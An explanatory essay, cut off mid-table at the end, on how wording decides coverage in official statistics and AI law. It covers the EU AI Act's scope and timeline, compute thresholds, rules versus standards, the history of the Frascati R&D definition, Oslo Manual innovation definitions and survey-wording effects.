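# How Definitions in Statistics and Law Decide What AI Oversight Covers

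## What definitions do in statistics and in law

A definition in a law or an official statistic determines which cases the law or statistic covers. Governments are now writing laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and each law has to state its scope, meaning the machines, companies and activities it applies to. If an AI system falls outside the scope of a safety law, that law places no duties on its maker, however dangerous the system is. Statisticians faced the same problem of scope much earlier. Before a national office can publish a figure for research spending, somebody has to decide what counts as research. Since the early 1960s, most offices have used the definition in the Frascati Manual, a guide from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

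### From a concept to a count

A definition needs more than a concept to be usable. If the concept is the use of AI by businesses, someone has to write the sentence that a respondent or an official will read. Conventions have to settle borderline cases, such as whether a spam filter counts, or an employee who drafts letters with a private chatbot account. A person then has to apply the wording and the conventions to a particular firm. Changing the wording, the conventions or the person will change the result, even if the concept stays the same.

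A change of definition altered the results of the US Census Bureau's regular survey of American firms. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". The Bureau then widened the question to use in any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* shows the measured share of AI users climbing gradually to about 10% under the old question, then jumping to 17% under the new one. The jump came from the wider question rather than a sudden rise in adoption, since firms that used AI only in marketing, administration or finance could now answer yes. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share stays between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

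The 10% and 17% figures are both valid, but they measure different things. A reader who joins them into one trend line will mistakenly see rapid growth.

### From a count to a duty

A legal definition has the same parts as a statistical one, but mistakes in applying it have much more serious consequences. One firm's wrong answer in a survey barely changes the published figure, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But if a company wrongly decides that its hiring software falls outside a law, the applicants it screens lose a protection, and no error elsewhere makes up for that. The company also has a financial stake in the answer, which a survey respondent normally does not.

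Schuett (2023), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what a law regulates (material scope), whom it regulates (personal scope), where it applies (territorial scope) and when it applies (temporal scope). The European Union's AI Act, the main law discussed below, has provisions on all four. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives their current wording. The Act applies to "AI systems", roughly machines that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and to "general-purpose AI models". It imposes duties on several kinds of company, mainly the "provider", who develops a system or model and markets it under its own name, and the "deployer", who uses a system. It covers companies outside Europe if people use the system's output inside the Union. It excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence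 or national security purposes, so its material scope depends on more than the definition of an AI system.

### Two ways to be wrong

In law, Schuett writes, a definition is over-inclusive if it includes cases that do not need regulation, given the regulation's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that it should include. He traces the ban on over-inclusion to the EU principle of proportionality, under which Union action may not go further than its objectives require. Under-inclusion is a problem because a law that leaves out cases it should cover is ineffective.

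Whether a definition has either error depends on the law's purpose. A law against biased hiring and a law against AI-assisted weapons building need to cover quite different systems, so a definition that suits one may be useless for the other.

A single definition can also cover both too much and too little. A law that defines AI by the ability to achieve goals would cover game-playing programs, which hardly need regulation, but would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because such a car fails at its goal.

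In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, 50 are risky. A legal definition covers 100 systems, of which 30 are risky. It misses the other 20 risky systems, or 40% of them. The remaining 70 systems it covers are harmless, so 70% of the companies' compliance work goes into systems that did not need it. The table compares this definition with a narrower and a wider one.

| Wording (invented figures) | Systems covered | Risky systems among them | Share of the 50 risky systems missed | Share of covered systems that are not risky |
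|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 40 | 20 | 60% | 50% |
| Original | 100 | 30 | 40% | 70% |
| Wider | 250 | 45 | 10% | 82% |

The wider wording adds 150 systems. Only 15 of them are risky, because the legislator had already covered the areas where risky systems were easiest to find.

Whether the wider definition is worthwhile depends on the cost of compliance for each covered system, *c*, and the harm the law avoids for each risky system it covers, *h*, neither of which appears in the definition. The original definition is worthwhile if 30*h* is greater than 100*c*, so *h* must be more than about 3.3 times *c*. The extension is worthwhile only if 15*h* is greater than 150*c*, so *h* must be more than ten times *c*. A legislator who estimates the harm at five times the compliance cost should keep the original wording, while one who estimates it at a hundred times should widen it. Many disagreements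 about how broad a definition should be are disagreements about how much harm the law would avoid for each risky system.

The arithmetic makes real laws look better than they are in two ways. First, it counts every risky system equally, whereas the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If one of the 20 missed systems could cause a disaster, "40% missed" greatly understates the problem. Second, it relies on knowing that there are 50 risky systems, and nobody knows that number for a real law. Companies that a law needlessly covers are aware of it and complain, but the systems it misses may go unnoticed until one of them does damage. Legislators therefore have better information about over-inclusion than about under-inclusion, and the EU cited over-inclusion when it narrowed one of the AI Act's definitions in 2026.

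### Proxies and thresholds

A law can't just refer to "risky systems", because companies and officials couldn't tell in advance which systems it covers. Legislators usually rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the law is about. Traffic law uses speed as a proxy for danger, and AI law often uses the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for what the model can do. The law then sets a threshold and treats cases above it differently from those below.

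Lowering a threshold can only add systems, so the number of missed risky systems falls or stays the same, while the number of harmless systems covered rises or stays the same. A legislator who wants to reduce both errors at once needs a better proxy or a second criterion. In the invented example, a better criterion might also cover 100 systems, but 40 of them would be risky. It would miss 20% of the risky systems instead of 40%, and 60% of the systems it covered would be harmless instead of 70%.

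### Precise rules and open standards

Schuett's other requirements for a legal definition include precision (it must be clear whether a case falls under it) and flexibility (it must survive technical progress). These two requirements conflict. A number is precise, but it becomes outdated in a fast-moving field.

Legal theorists usually discuss this tension as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas whoever judges the case gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules typically take more work to create because lawmakers have to work out the answer in advance, but standards tend to take more work to use because every driver and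 every judge has to work it out again. Kaplow added that people can more easily find out what a rule requires, so they are more likely to follow it.

The number of cases therefore matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a precise rule costs a regulator €2 million more to write than a standard and saves €10,000 in legal advice and official time on each case. The rule breaks even at the 200th case. Thousands of similar hiring tools would justify the expense, but a handful of the most advanced AI models each year might not, especially if the rule needs rewriting before the 200th model arrives. A serious argument for writing the rule anyway is that what a standard requires is decided only after the event, which may be too late for a model that could do irreversible harm.

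Kaplow distinguished how complex a law is from when its content is set, so a rule can be simple or complex. A limit of 100 kilometres an hour is crude, since it is too strict on an empty road and too lax in fog, but a limit that varied with weather and traffic would still be a rule.

Real laws mix rules and standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The starting date, 2 December 2026, is a rule. But for systems that were not built to generate such material, the ban depends partly on whether the provider has taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures, which is a standard. The lawmakers made this standard more specific by giving examples, such as filtering outputs and training a model to refuse.

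### Some machine-learning vocabulary

AI laws borrow terms from engineering. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training means adjusting those values using data. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. An AI system is the larger product that contains the model, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters.

Engineers measure the work of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step. For a language model, a common approximation is

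training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. The 6 is made up of about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four to work out the adjustment. Inference needs only the first part, about two operations per parameter for each token.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) calculates the compute needed to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens in three passes. The formula gives 6 × 8 billion × 10 billion × 3, or 1.44 × 10^21 FLOP. A single high-end Nvidia chip would need about 1,053 hours, or roughly 44 days. This amount of compute is about one seven-thousandth of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold the AI Act uses to identify the most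 capable models.

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art teacher. This is awkward for any law that uses computation as its proxy, because the student gains abilities that came from somebody else's computation. A lawmaker who writes "fine-tuning" into a statute also has to choose between two usages of the term. The report presents distillation as a way of fine-tuning, while *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* treats the two as alternatives, with fine-tuning suited to narrow tasks and distillation to passing on general reasoning.

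### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about AI systems and the risks of their uses. The Council and the European Parliament then made several changes, including a new chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the Act regulates systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. A company that builds a model and sells a chatbot based on it can have duties under both sets of rules.

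The track for systems has four levels, which the European Commission's *AI Act* describes on its overview page:

- **Prohibited practices.** There are nine, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases.
- **High-risk systems.** Some are safety components of regulated products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. Others belong to a list of sensitive uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or deciding on loans.
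- **Systems with transparency duties.** Providers of systems that generate synthetic images, sound or text, for example, must mark the output as artificial.
- **Everything else.** Most AI systems are here, and the Act adds no specific requirements for them.

On the other track, all providers of general-purpose models have certain duties, and those whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk have more.

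Some of these parts do not apply yet. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which incorporates the 2026 amendments.

| Date | What starts to apply | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties, the first eight prohibitions | Yes |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers | Yes |
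| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application | Yes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition (sexual deepfakes and child abuse material); marking duty for content generators already on the market before August 2026 | Yes |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses | No |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | No |

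Providers of the most advanced models thus had a year in which they owed duties that the European Commission could not yet enforce. The high-risk requirements still do not apply. Under the original timetable every rule would have applied by August 2027, but the law states its high-risk requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to Europe's standardisation bodies. Their "harmonised standards" are detailed specifications, and so closer to rules in Kaplow's sense. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI. As Kaplow's analysis would suggest, giving a law its content in advance takes substantial resources, which in this case included time.

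The dates also help define which systems are covered. Under the European Union's amended text, the high-risk duties apply to a system that was already on the market before their starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If a company starts selling private employers a program that sorts job applications in November 2027 and doesn't change its design, it will have none of the high-risk duties for that program, while a competitor that launches an identical one in late December will have all of them.

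## How official statistics came to define research and development

For decades, American officials published figures on industrial research without defining research. The figures came from directories of laboratories. The US National Research Council, which advised the federal government on science, issued the first directory in 1920 with about 300 entries. Its compilers used what they called a "liberal interpretation" and listed every laboratory that sent in its details and did any research at all. In *What is Science?*, a history of the official definition, Godin (2007) concludes that each firm decided for itself which of its activities counted as research.

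This did little harm while people used the directories to look up laboratories, but then they began to count the entries. In 1940 the Work Projects Administration, a federal employment agency, reported that the number of organisations with research laboratories had grown from about 900 in 1927 to more than 1,700 in 1938. Without a definition, nobody could tell how much of this growth was new research and how much came from firms that had begun to call their testing rooms laboratories. The agency's analysts warned that the data limited the accuracy of their tables.

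Estimates of how much research was basic and how much was applied were no better. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, estimated that the nation spent nearly six times as much on applied research as on basic research, meaning research without a practical end in view. He counted all university research as basic and all research in industry and government as applied, so a company that hired more physicists to do basic research raised the estimate of applied spending.

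### Anthony's three categories

In the early 1950s the US Department of Defense wanted to know which firms could take on military research in a war. It asked Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School to survey industry. Anthony found that firms disagreed about what counted as research and which expenses to include. Nearly all left out routine work, but they differed on whether to include testing, pilot plants, design or market studies. Differences in accounting alone could change a figure for industrial research by up to 20%.

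Anthony therefore wrote definitions and added lists to settle borderline cases. Pilot plants and design counted as research and development, while market research, legal work, technical services and production did not. During the 1950s, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, adopted his three categories, rewrote them and extended them from industry to government, universities and non-profit bodies.

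| Category | Anthony's definition | Share of industry's research spending | NSF's definition | Share of national research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (Anthony's "uncommitted") research | A planned search for new knowledge, with or without an application in view | 8% | Original investigation without specific commercial objectives | 9.1% |
| Applied research | Using existing knowledge to create a new product or process | 42% | Investigation to discover new scientific knowledge, with commercial objectives | 22.6% |
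| Development | Using existing knowledge to improve a present product or process | 50% | Solving non-routine problems in turning findings into products or processes | 68.3% |

The larger share for development in the last column doesn't show that the country as a whole put more emphasis on development than industry did. If engineers designed a new kind of pump from well-understood physics, Anthony would have called their work applied research because the product was new, while the NSF would have called it development because the engineers weren't looking for new scientific knowledge. As Godin points out, Anthony sorted projects by their result and the NSF sorted them by their motive. We can't tell from the published shares how much of the difference comes from the new definitions and how much from the added sectors.

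Anthony also concentrated on laboratories with somewhat more than 15 employees, a choice that outlasted his survey. In a related 1952 report, he and a co-author counted almost 3,000 industrial research organisations, more than half of which had fewer than 15 staff. He focused on larger laboratories because many of the small ones mainly did quality control. This was reasonable for finding military contractors, which would need large laboratories anyway, but less suitable for measuring how much research a whole country did, as the NSF and later the OECD wanted to do.

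### The first Frascati Manual

By 1960 several Western countries were running surveys of research and development with broadly similar definitions, and the OECD set out to make them a common standard. *Frascati Manual and Evolution in the Collection of Data on Work* (Kuusisto and Flowers, 2024) traces the political interest to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which made Western governments want to know how much research their economies did. The OECD published the first edition of the Frascati Manual in 1963 and named it after the Italian town where experts had drafted it.

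Statisticians were to measure research and development (R&D) by adding up all the activity of specialised research organisations, subtracting whatever part of it was not research, and then adding the R&D done elsewhere, such as in production units. The last step was the hardest because a statistical office can easily get a list of research institutes, but not of production departments where two engineers are working on something new.

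The first edition used novelty to separate research from other work, counting work that broke new ground as R&D and excluding work that followed an established routine. It counted the design of a prototype but not the design work for manufacturing it. The OECD largely ignored inventors working at home because data on them was hard to collect, not because it doubted that their work was research.

The 1963 edition defined basic research, applied research, and development separately but had no definition of R&D as a whole. The second edition, in 1970, defined R&D as "creative work undertaken on a systematic basis" to add to scientific and technical knowledge and to find new uses for it.

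### What "systematic" came to mean

The word "systematic" had long been used in discussions of science, and Godin distinguishes three meanings. In the oldest, research is systematic if it arranges observations into general laws. In another, it is systematic if it follows the scientific method. A careful inventor in a shed could do systematic research in either sense, because both describe how a person works.

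The third meaning came from industry. Between 1915 and 1935, research managers at Kodak, AT&T, General Electric and Westinghouse published works on how to organise industrial research, and the National Research Council promoted their ideas. The 1940 report of the Work Projects Administration contrasted the haphazard inventors of colonial times with the laboratories of modern corporations. These writers considered research systematic if an organisation ran it with permanent staff and its own funds. A study for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, later made the conditions explicit. People had to work on the activity for a significant number of hours a year, follow a programme and have money set aside for it, which excluded sporadic work even if its method was scientific.

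Godin attributes the success of this narrower meaning to how statistical offices ran their surveys. Surveying all of a country's tens of thousands of firms is expensive, so the offices surveyed every large performer of research but only a sample of the smaller ones, if any. Large firms could also answer more easily because their separate laboratories had separate accounts. His evidence is mainly that the survey practice and the narrower meaning spread together, so there may be other causes. But the practice would have had much the same effect on the figures whatever the word meant, because the research of firms that weren't surveyed would still have gone unreported.

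### Keeping development in

Economists objected early to including development in R&D. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, argued in 1962 that development was adjustment, not original invention. Jacob Schmookler, who studied patents and invention, accepted that development problems were not routine but thought that solving them often required no inventive ability. In 1965 David Novick of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, proposed that officials examine research and development separately.

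All three lost the argument because development made up most of what industrial and military laboratories did, and because governments wanted to promote new technology. Based on the NSF's shares, leaving out development would have cut the national total by more than two-thirds and raised basic research's share of it from 9% to 29%.

However, the decision hid little information. The NSF published the three categories separately, so anyone who agreed with Novick could add up just the first two. The objectors' real complaint was about the headline number, which politicians and journalists were likely to quote as spending on "research". Readers would have found it much harder to recover the spending on work that fell outside R&D altogether.

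### Leaving related activities out

Scientists depend on work that is not itself research, such as collecting data, testing materials, setting measurement standards and running libraries. Statisticians call this work "related scientific activities". In 1938 a US government committee counted the collection of statistics and mapping data as research if it would probably lead to new knowledge. The committee reported that most of the disagreement over its definition concerned activities of this kind.

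In 1963 the OECD excluded routine data collection from R&D unless it directly served an R&D project, and the rule still applies. Keeping daily temperature records is not R&D, but investigating a new way to measure temperature is. A climate scientist may need a century of those daily records, but R&D figures include the cost of collecting them only if someone did so as part of a research project.

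Godin attributes the exclusion mainly to ideology, since people at the time regarded research as a higher kind of work than testing or record-keeping. That attitude existed, but the cost of measuring these activities seems to explain at least as much. The NSF tried to measure them in the American government and put them at $199 million in the early 1950s, or 7.8% of federal scientific activities, with data collection making up nearly 70% of that amount. It later restricted the survey to data collection and the distribution of scientific information, and found that these took only about 1% to 2% of the federal total. It stopped measuring them in 1978, which it might have done even without any prejudice against the work.

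That reasoning applies less well outside rich countries. The first Frascati Manual acknowledged that in some countries a related activity might take more people and money than R&D. UNESCO stressed this point. Developing countries got most of their technology from abroad, so they needed people who could test, adapt and document it. UNESCO's officials doubted that a method designed for a country with 200,000 engineers would be much use in one with 200.

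The Soviet Union used a broader definition, reporting its statistics under the single heading of "science", which covered training, design and museums as well as research. Comparing the Soviet total directly with American R&D would have overstated Soviet research. UNESCO wanted a standard that could include both blocs, and its members adopted one in 1978. It defined "scientific and technological activities" as R&D, scientific and technical education, and a long list of services that included libraries, museums, geological surveys, patent work and quality control.

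UNESCO never collected the full set of figures. Governments showed little interest, and after pilot surveys in seven countries, experts reported that the purpose was unclear and the definition hard to interpret. The United States left the organisation in 1984, which deprived the statisticians of money and staff. The OECD's members had refused to adopt the broader standard, partly because they would have lost control of their own methods. In practice, UNESCO too surveyed only R&D, and did so irregularly.

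### How much research the surveys missed

In 1984 the economist Alfred Kleinknecht checked how much R&D the official Dutch survey was missing. *Firm Size and Innovation* (Kleinknecht 1989) describes his questionnaire, which went to about 3,000 manufacturing firms with ten or more employees, of which 63.1% replied. He printed the Frascati definition on the back flap, in the same Dutch text that the national statistics office used, but asked about R&D in a different way.

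The official survey asked firms how much money they had spent on R&D, which they could answer only if their accounts were detailed enough. Kleinknecht instead asked how many working years they had spent on it and accepted rough estimates. He first asked whether the firm had an R&D department. If it had none, he explained that other departments might do R&D too, for instance if the sales department developed a new product, and asked whether anything like this had happened during the year.

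| Employees | Firms with R&D, official survey (1981) | Firms with R&D, Kleinknecht's estimate (1983) | Firms with an R&D department, Kleinknecht's estimate (1983) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–99 | 155 | 435 | 117 |
| 100–199 | 158 | 345 | 178 |
| 200–499 | 138 | 248 | 128 |
| 500 or more | 141 | 155 | 107 |

The two surveys found nearly the same number of firms with R&D among the largest firms, but among the smallest in the table, Kleinknecht found almost three times as many as the official survey. The official numbers are much closer to his count of firms with an R&D department, although the definition of R&D did not require a firm to have one.

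Kleinknecht's estimates could be wrong in either direction. He assumed that firms that didn't reply had no R&D, which makes the estimates too low. But he had enclosed a letter from the economics minister, whose ministry paid R&D subsidies, and some firms may have exaggerated to make a good impression. The statistics office sometimes telephoned firms to check doubtful answers and disregarded work that didn't fit the definition. Kleinknecht made no such calls, so some of the additional R&D he found might not have fit it either. He thought these problems explained only a small part of the difference between his figures and the office's. He accepted that much, if not all, of the informal work he had found was development.

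Godin reports that Kleinknecht measured about four times as many working years of R&D in small and medium-sized firms as the government survey had, and concluded that the official survey underestimated total R&D by as much as 33%. The 33% is best read as an upper limit, because figures in the 1989 article point to a smaller gap. The official survey found that firms with 500 or more employees did about 90% of Dutch manufacturing R&D, while Kleinknecht put their share at 77.3%. If the official survey measured the large firms correctly at 90 units out of a total of 100, and those 90 units were really 77.3% of all R&D, then the true total was about 116 units and the survey missed 14% of it.

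By his figures, about nine of the 16 missing units were in firms with 50 to 499 employees, which the official survey covered, and about seven were in firms with 10 to 49, which it usually left out. A simpler questionnaire might have found the nine, but the office would have had to question thousands more firms to find the other seven.

### The OECD's compromise over "systematic"

In the early 1990s the OECD discussed what to do about informal R&D. According to Godin, its experts considered deleting "systematic" from the definition but kept it because it helped exclude activities that were not R&D. They also rejected a proposal to define "systematic" as "permanent and organised". Instead they set a minimum of one full-time equivalent a year for what they called core R&D. A full-time equivalent is one person's full working year, so two people who each spend half their time on R&D add up to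 one.

The threshold of one working year was easier to apply than the word, but it excluded many of the firms that had prompted the discussion. Kleinknecht had estimated that 33% of firms, and 50% in service industries, devoted less than one working year to R&D. Excluding them would remove a much smaller share of R&D labour than of firms, since each contributes less than a year. Such a threshold therefore has little effect on a national R&D total but greatly reduces the count of firms that do research.

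### Five criteria and a software project

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) finally explains the word "systematic". Work is systematic if people plan it and keep records of both the process and the outcome. The work may be occasional, and in a small firm, assigning one employee to a specific problem can be enough, provided a researcher takes part. The explanation doesn't require a permanent laboratory or a minimum number of working years.

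The definition has changed little since 1970. It describes R&D as creative and systematic work done to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. The 2015 edition added five criteria, all of which an activity must meet to count as R&D.

A hypothetical company that maintains lifts shows how the test works. The company spends eight person-years on software to predict breakdowns. Programmers spend four of these building an app for its technicians with existing tools. One goes into training a standard, publicly available machine-learning model on the company's fault records. The other three go into developing a new learning algorithm, because existing ones perform badly when breakdowns are rare and nobody in the industry is known to have solved the problem.

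The OECD expressly excludes software that programmers create with existing tools from its definition of R&D, so the app does not count. The other two tasks have to be judged by the full test.

| Criterion | What the work must involve | Standard model | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Findings new to the business and not already in use in its industry | No, it uses available knowledge | Yes |
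| Creative | Original concepts or ideas that improve on existing knowledge | No | Yes |
| Uncertain | Doubt at the outset about the result, the cost or the time | Partly, since nobody knows how accurate the predictions will be | Yes, it may not work at all |
| Systematic | A plan, a budget and records | Yes | Yes |
| Transferable or reproducible | Results that other researchers could use or repeat | Yes | Yes, if the team writes them down |

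The company should therefore report three of the eight years as R&D. They count even if the algorithm fails, because a negative result is also knowledge. They also count if the company keeps the algorithm secret, as long as its own researchers can use the records. But if the team had taken apart a competitor's product to copy its algorithm, the work would fail the test of novelty, however difficult it was.

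Novelty is the hardest criterion for the company to check because it depends on what the rest of the industry already does, and competitors keep their algorithms secret. If the company's accounts show the project as a single item, a manager may report all eight years as R&D, or none of them if the company has no R&D department. A February 2025 draft of the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025) advises statisticians to encourage firms to keep records that separate the phases of a software project. The draft warns that many software projects do not fully meet the criteria of novelty, creativity and uncertainty. The final version, published that June, also covers machine-learning projects.

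### The American narrowing of "development"

The 2015 edition also changed American figures, although the OECD said its definitions were the same in substance as earlier ones. It stated more explicitly that R&D excludes "pre-production development", which is non-experimental work on a product before full production starts. In the manual's example of a fighter bomber, designing and flight-testing the aircraft is R&D, but building a trial batch so that the air force can try out a system already proven to work is not. If the trials reveal a problem that needs new experimental work, that work is R&D. The OECD concedes that finding the dividing line takes "engineering judgement".

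In July 2016 the White House budget office told federal agencies to leave pre-production development out of their R&D reports. In particular, they were to exclude a category of defence spending that pays mostly for upgrades to weapons already in service or approved for full production. The change reduced reported federal R&D funding for the 2017 fiscal year by 19%, from $155.0 billion to $125.3 billion, according to *Statistical Definition of Development Clarified* (2021) from the NSF's statistical centre, NCSES.

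The change could easily have misled people about the trend. In a slightly wider series that includes research facilities, the total was $150.4 billion for 2016 on the old definition and $127.3 billion for 2017 on the new one. Comparing these figures would have shown an apparent 15% cut. On the new definition, the 2016 total was $126.1 billion, so funding rose by 1%. To address the problem, NCSES published totals on both definitions for 2000 to 2016. The wider AI question in the Census Bureau's business survey created the opposite risk, that people would see growth that hadn't happened.

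The new instruction also showed that agencies had been reading the old definition differently. NASA removed about $2 billion of development from its reports, while the Department of Energy, which may have had some similar work, had never included any and so had nothing to remove. In interviews, defence contractors said they did not regard a substantial share of the excluded work as R&D, which supported the change. It is therefore reasonable to call the change a clarification, as NCSES does, although it affected about $30 billion a year. It also brought the official figures a little closer to what Kuznets and Novick had wanted half a century earlier.

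### Comparability over time and between countries

Godin argues that statisticians built the definition around what they could easily count and what their contemporaries valued, and that this led governments to neglect small firms in science policy. Kuusisto and Flowers put more weight on the fact that member countries negotiated the manual. Those countries had to balance wider coverage against keeping figures comparable over time, because every extension of the definition would have made some country's new figures incomparable with its earlier ones.

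Comparability is a good reason to keep a definition that countries have used to collect figures for decades. It is a weaker justification for the choices of the early 1960s, when there was no international series to protect. Defenders of the manual also tend to overlook that a constant undercount can distort comparisons between countries, even though it leaves each country's trend intact.

In a made-up case, two countries each do 100 units of R&D. Small firms do 20 of them in the first country and 50 in the second. If official surveys find all the R&D in large firms but only a quarter of it in small ones, as Kleinknecht's labour figures suggest, the first country will report 85 units and the second 62.5. The second country will appear to do about a quarter less research than the first, and the gap will persist even though the statistics are consistent from year to year. Roper (1999) raised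 this concern about international comparisons in *Under-reporting of R & D in small firms*, and attributed the under-reporting to small firms' emphasis on development and their informal way of organising it.

Statisticians could have kept the core definition stable and still covered more work by publishing separate figures for activities outside the core. In the first edition of its Frascati Manual, the OECD recommended that countries measure related activities alongside R&D and report them separately whenever possible, but few governments were interested enough to do so.

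## How official statistics defined innovation and how survey wording changes the count

R&D statistics measure what firms put into research, mainly money and working time. A drug company that spends €5 million on a failed compound adds €5 million to the national total, but a haulier that halves its delivery times with route-planning software from a supplier adds nothing, because it did no research. Godin notes that R&D surveys also favoured manufacturing over services, and technology over changes in how a firm organises its work.

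Innovation statistics fill part of this gap. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), the current international guide to measuring innovation, treats R&D as neither necessary nor sufficient for innovation, so the haulier counts as an innovator and the drug company may not.

Innovation proved harder to define than R&D. R&D usually shows up in payrolls and budgets, at least in firms with a laboratory, but someone has to judge whether a change is new enough to count as an innovation. In a later article on how statisticians defined their concepts, Godin quotes scholars who had given up on the word. The economist Fritz Machlup wrote in 1962, "We shall do better without the word innovation." In 1974 two researchers suggested dropping "technological innovation" from surveys because everyone interpreted it differently. Others complained that people assumed innovation was a good thing. That assumption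 gives managers a reason to report innovations when they fill in a questionnaire.

### Four editions of the Oslo Manual

The OECD published the first edition of the Oslo Manual in 1992 and named it after the city where its experts had approved it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has co-published it since the second edition. Later editions broadened the definition of innovation and covered more industries.

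| Edition | What counted as innovation | Industries |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | New or significantly changed products and processes, if technological | Manufacturing |
| 1997 | New or significantly improved products and processes, if technological | Manufacturing and several service industries |
| 2005 | New or significantly improved products and processes, technological or not, plus new marketing and organisational methods | Manufacturing and market services |
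| 2018 | New or improved products and business processes | The whole business sector |

Suppose a furniture maker reorganised its workshop into self-managing teams. Under the first two editions of the *Oslo Manual*, this would not count as an innovation, because it involved no new technology. Under the third it would be an organisational innovation, and under the fourth a business process innovation. The OECD and Eurostat broadened the definition in the third edition (2005), citing a growing sense that the technological definition missed much of the innovation in services.

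The OECD currently defines an innovation as a new or improved product or business process that "differs significantly from the firm's previous products or business processes" and that the firm has put on the market or into use. A product on the market counts even if nobody buys it, but a prototype that is never released or used does not. After testing the questions on trial respondents, the OECD merged process, organisational and marketing innovation into a single type, which covers six business functions from production to administration. Because an innovation may damage health or the environment, the official term doesn't imply the praise that the word carries in ordinary speech.

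The word "significantly" causes most of the difficulty. The OECD concedes that the boundary is "unavoidably subjective" because it depends on each firm's circumstances. An improvement to an online service may be minor for a large firm in a research-intensive industry and significant for a small firm in another industry, so the two firms could give opposite answers about the same improvement and both be right. In Kaplow's terms, "significantly" is a standard rather than a rule, and each respondent decides what it means.

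Godin argues that the measurement manuals failed to stabilise definitions. This is a fair criticism for innovation but much less so for R&D, whose definition has barely changed since 1970. But if statisticians had kept the 1992 definition of innovation, they would still be leaving out every service firm.

### Counting innovations or firms, and new to whom

Statisticians had to choose between counting innovations and counting the firms that introduce them. Suppose two countries have 100 firms each. In the first, 30 firms introduce one innovation each, and in the second, ten firms introduce five each. The second country has more innovations, 50 against 30, but the first has three times the share of innovative firms.

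Counting innovations seems closer to what most people want to know, and researchers have done it by searching trade journals for announcements. The OECD warns that this method favours successful products and misses changes too modest to announce. It also leaves out firms with nothing to announce. The OECD therefore recommends surveying a representative sample of firms, so that statisticians can calculate the share that innovate, but this measure treats a firm with one new invoicing system the same as a firm with 40 new drugs.

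The other choice was whether an innovation has to be new to the market or only to the firm. The OECD chose the looser test, so a bakery that starts taking orders online years after its competitors is an innovator by the Oslo definition. It did so because the spread of existing ideas can create a great deal of economic and social value. Little is lost, because statisticians can also ask firms whether a product was new to the market, as Norway's do, and anyone who prefers the stricter test can use that figure.

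Testing whether something is new to the firm makes the count depend on where one firm ends and another begins. If a parent company passes its new payroll system on to ten subsidiaries, each subsidiary counts as having innovated, but if a single company of the same size extends the system from one division to the other nine, those later adoptions don't count.

Respondents don't always follow the definition. Hoskens and Debackere (2024), in *Do long and short innovation survey forms yield comparable results?*, cite interviews in which people at large firms tended to count only products that were new to the market. Such firms will report fewer innovations than the definition covers.

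### What the questionnaire does to the answer

In the European innovation survey for 2008, 30% of Norwegian firms had introduced a new product or process, compared with 39% in Sweden, 42% in Denmark and 51% in Finland. Norway's mix of industries explained part of the gap. But Norway's economy was doing very well, so its statisticians had reason to suspect their questionnaire. It combined questions about innovation and R&D, while most countries ran separate surveys.

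In *A question of context*, Wilhelmsen (2012) tested whether this mattered. In late 2011 he took the R&D section out of the questionnaire and sent the rest to two new random samples of firms with 10 to 49 employees. Firms in only one of the samples were legally required to reply. He compared both samples with similar firms in the regular survey, which covered the same three years.

| Questionnaire | Firms in sample | Response rate | Innovators, all ten industries | Innovators, without construction |
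|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D and innovation, mandatory | 1,020 | 96% | 19% | 22% |
| Innovation only, mandatory | 819 | 95% | 30% | 32% |
| Innovation only, voluntary | 674 | 41% | Not available | 41% |

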